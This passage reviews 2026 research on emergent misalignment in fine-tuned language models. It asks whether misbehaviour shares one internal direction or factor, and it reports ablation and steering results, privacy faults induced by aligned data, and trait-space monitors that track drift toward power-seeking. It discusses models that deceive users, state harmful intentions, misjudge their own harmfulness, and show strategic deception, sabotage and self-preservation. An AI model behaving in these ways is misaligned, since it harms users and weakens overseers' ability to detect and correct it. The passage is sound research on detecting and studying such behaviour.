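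*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares eight open models after training on 13 data sets. It measures eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items, excluding items on the subject of the training. In its component analysis, one pattern was dominant and deception was partly separate. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate had very different profiles. Control models, trained on good answers to the same prompts, showed almost no misalignment, so the test prompts alone did not cause the differences. Most of the change can lie along one dimension while the remaining variation determines whether a model deceives its users or insults them.

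Evidence from inside models also counts against a single misalignment direction. Researchers compare directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Earlier work found similarities above 0.8 between misalignment directions from different data sets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found high similarity only when the data sets had a similar format. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

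They then tried to repair the model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. If both directions had represented the same general badness, removing either one should have lowered the rate.

Li and colleagues propose that misbehaviour spreads to whatever resembles the training data. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations, and found that the fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts (mean rank correlation −0.73). They calculated the correlation on averages of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, so the relation for individual prompts must be weaker. Even so, if fine-tuning had given the models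 a general "evil" character, they should have misbehaved on distant prompts as well.

A model can also learn bad behaviour from only good examples. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on conversations in which sharing data is appropriate, such as sharing research data with other scientists. The models then sometimes recommended sharing people's private data. Misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4 percent to between 11.9 and 31.2 percent. On the usual questions for detecting emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2.0 percent of the time.

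Bakman and colleagues found similar effects for gender equality and physical safety, and the three misalignment directions were nearly at right angles to one another. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably prevent the privacy fault, but adding 50 good examples about privacy did. These models might still have a general alignment trait, but if so, it did not prevent or reveal the fault.

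Some of the broader results may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after a few good examples, much as Wang and colleagues' model recovered almost completely after 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* concludes that such changes may partly reflect superficial properties of the data, and recommends controlling for response length. A quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that training has restored a single factor underlying aligned behaviour.

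### One main direction of drift

One study, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), does find a dominant direction of change. The researchers tracked honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They defined a direction for each trait as the difference between a model's activations when instructed to show the trait and when instructed to do the opposite. During fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each of the seven directions.

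In 48 training runs on four data sets, one component accounted for 78.6 percent of the variation in this movement. As models moved along it, their activations shifted away from harmlessness and helpfulness and toward power-seeking. The seven directions overlap, which could inflate the figure, but the share was still between 67.2 and 98.3 percent after the researchers corrected for this.

Training on harmless school mathematics moved two of the models in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice did, though less far, so this component cannot be read as a scale from good to evil. The distance a model moved along it also did not reliably indicate how often the model gave misaligned answers. Two versions of a Llama model had moved equally far, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0 percent of the time and the other 29.2 percent.

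Nghiem and colleagues then trained models on either good or dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the good answers moved the Llama model's activations 72 percent as far as training on the dangerous ones did. But across the four models, at most 0.46 percent of responses were misaligned after training on the good answers, compared with 7.4 to 26.4 percent after training on the dangerous ones.

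They also used the measurements to detect models that gave misaligned answers more than 6 percent of the time. A detector based on the main component alone missed 18.9 percent of these models, while one based on all seven traits missed 1.8 percent. The smaller components therefore contain much of the information a developer needs. The main component seems to combine harmful change with the general effect of further training.

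### A direction inside a model and a factor across models

A direction inside a model describes how its behaviours change together when its activations shift along it, whereas a factor across models describes how finished models differ from one another. Either can exist without the other. If all models have moved equally far along a direction, it creates no factor, because the models don't differ on it. A factor can also arise without any shared direction if some developers put in more effort than others.

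*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) shows how training can create a factor. The researchers made three sizes of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training them on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them again on correct examples. For each of the 15 resulting versions, including the originals, they measured how harmful its answers were, which intentions it stated and how harmful it judged itself to be. The three scores had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.90, so a first component would capture about 91 percent of their variance. That factor exists because the researchers deliberately produced good and bad versions of the same models.

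Even here, the measures did not always change by similar amounts. After the corrective training, the trivia models' average score for harmful intentions fell from 0.92 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the harmfulness of their answers fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Asking these models about their intentions would therefore have overstated how much the training had corrected them.

A broad training effect can also leave hardly any factor across models. Suppose a form of training raises every test score by *d* points, half of the models have received it, and all other differences between models are unrelated from test to test with a standard deviation of *s*. The correlation between any two tests is then

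*r = (d²/4) / (d²/4 + s²)*

With OpenAI's mean improvement of 9.1 points, the correlation is 0.08 for a hypothetical *s* of 15 points and 0.45 for an *s* of 5 points. OpenAI's training result is therefore consistent with the mean correlation of 0.107 that the same researchers found among released models. Training can improve most behaviours together while other differences between models, such as their size and specialised training, hide the effect.

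A real internal direction should therefore produce a common factor only among models that training has moved different distances along it. Training one behaviour should improve the others only if the common factor comes from a shared mechanism. If the factor comes from developers' separate efforts on each behaviour, training a model against flattery should leave its honesty and its willingness to cheat unchanged.

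Researchers could test the connection by steering one model along a persona direction and measuring all 37 of Petrova and Burden's behaviours at each strength. If the general factor across models reflects the same mechanism, the behaviours with the highest loadings, such as strategic deception and long-horizon sabotage, should change most, and self-preservation should hardly change. Repeating this in models from several developers would show whether the same behaviours are linked in each. Researchers would have to compare the changes in behaviour rather than the directions, because a direction in one model's activation space has no fixed meaning in another's.
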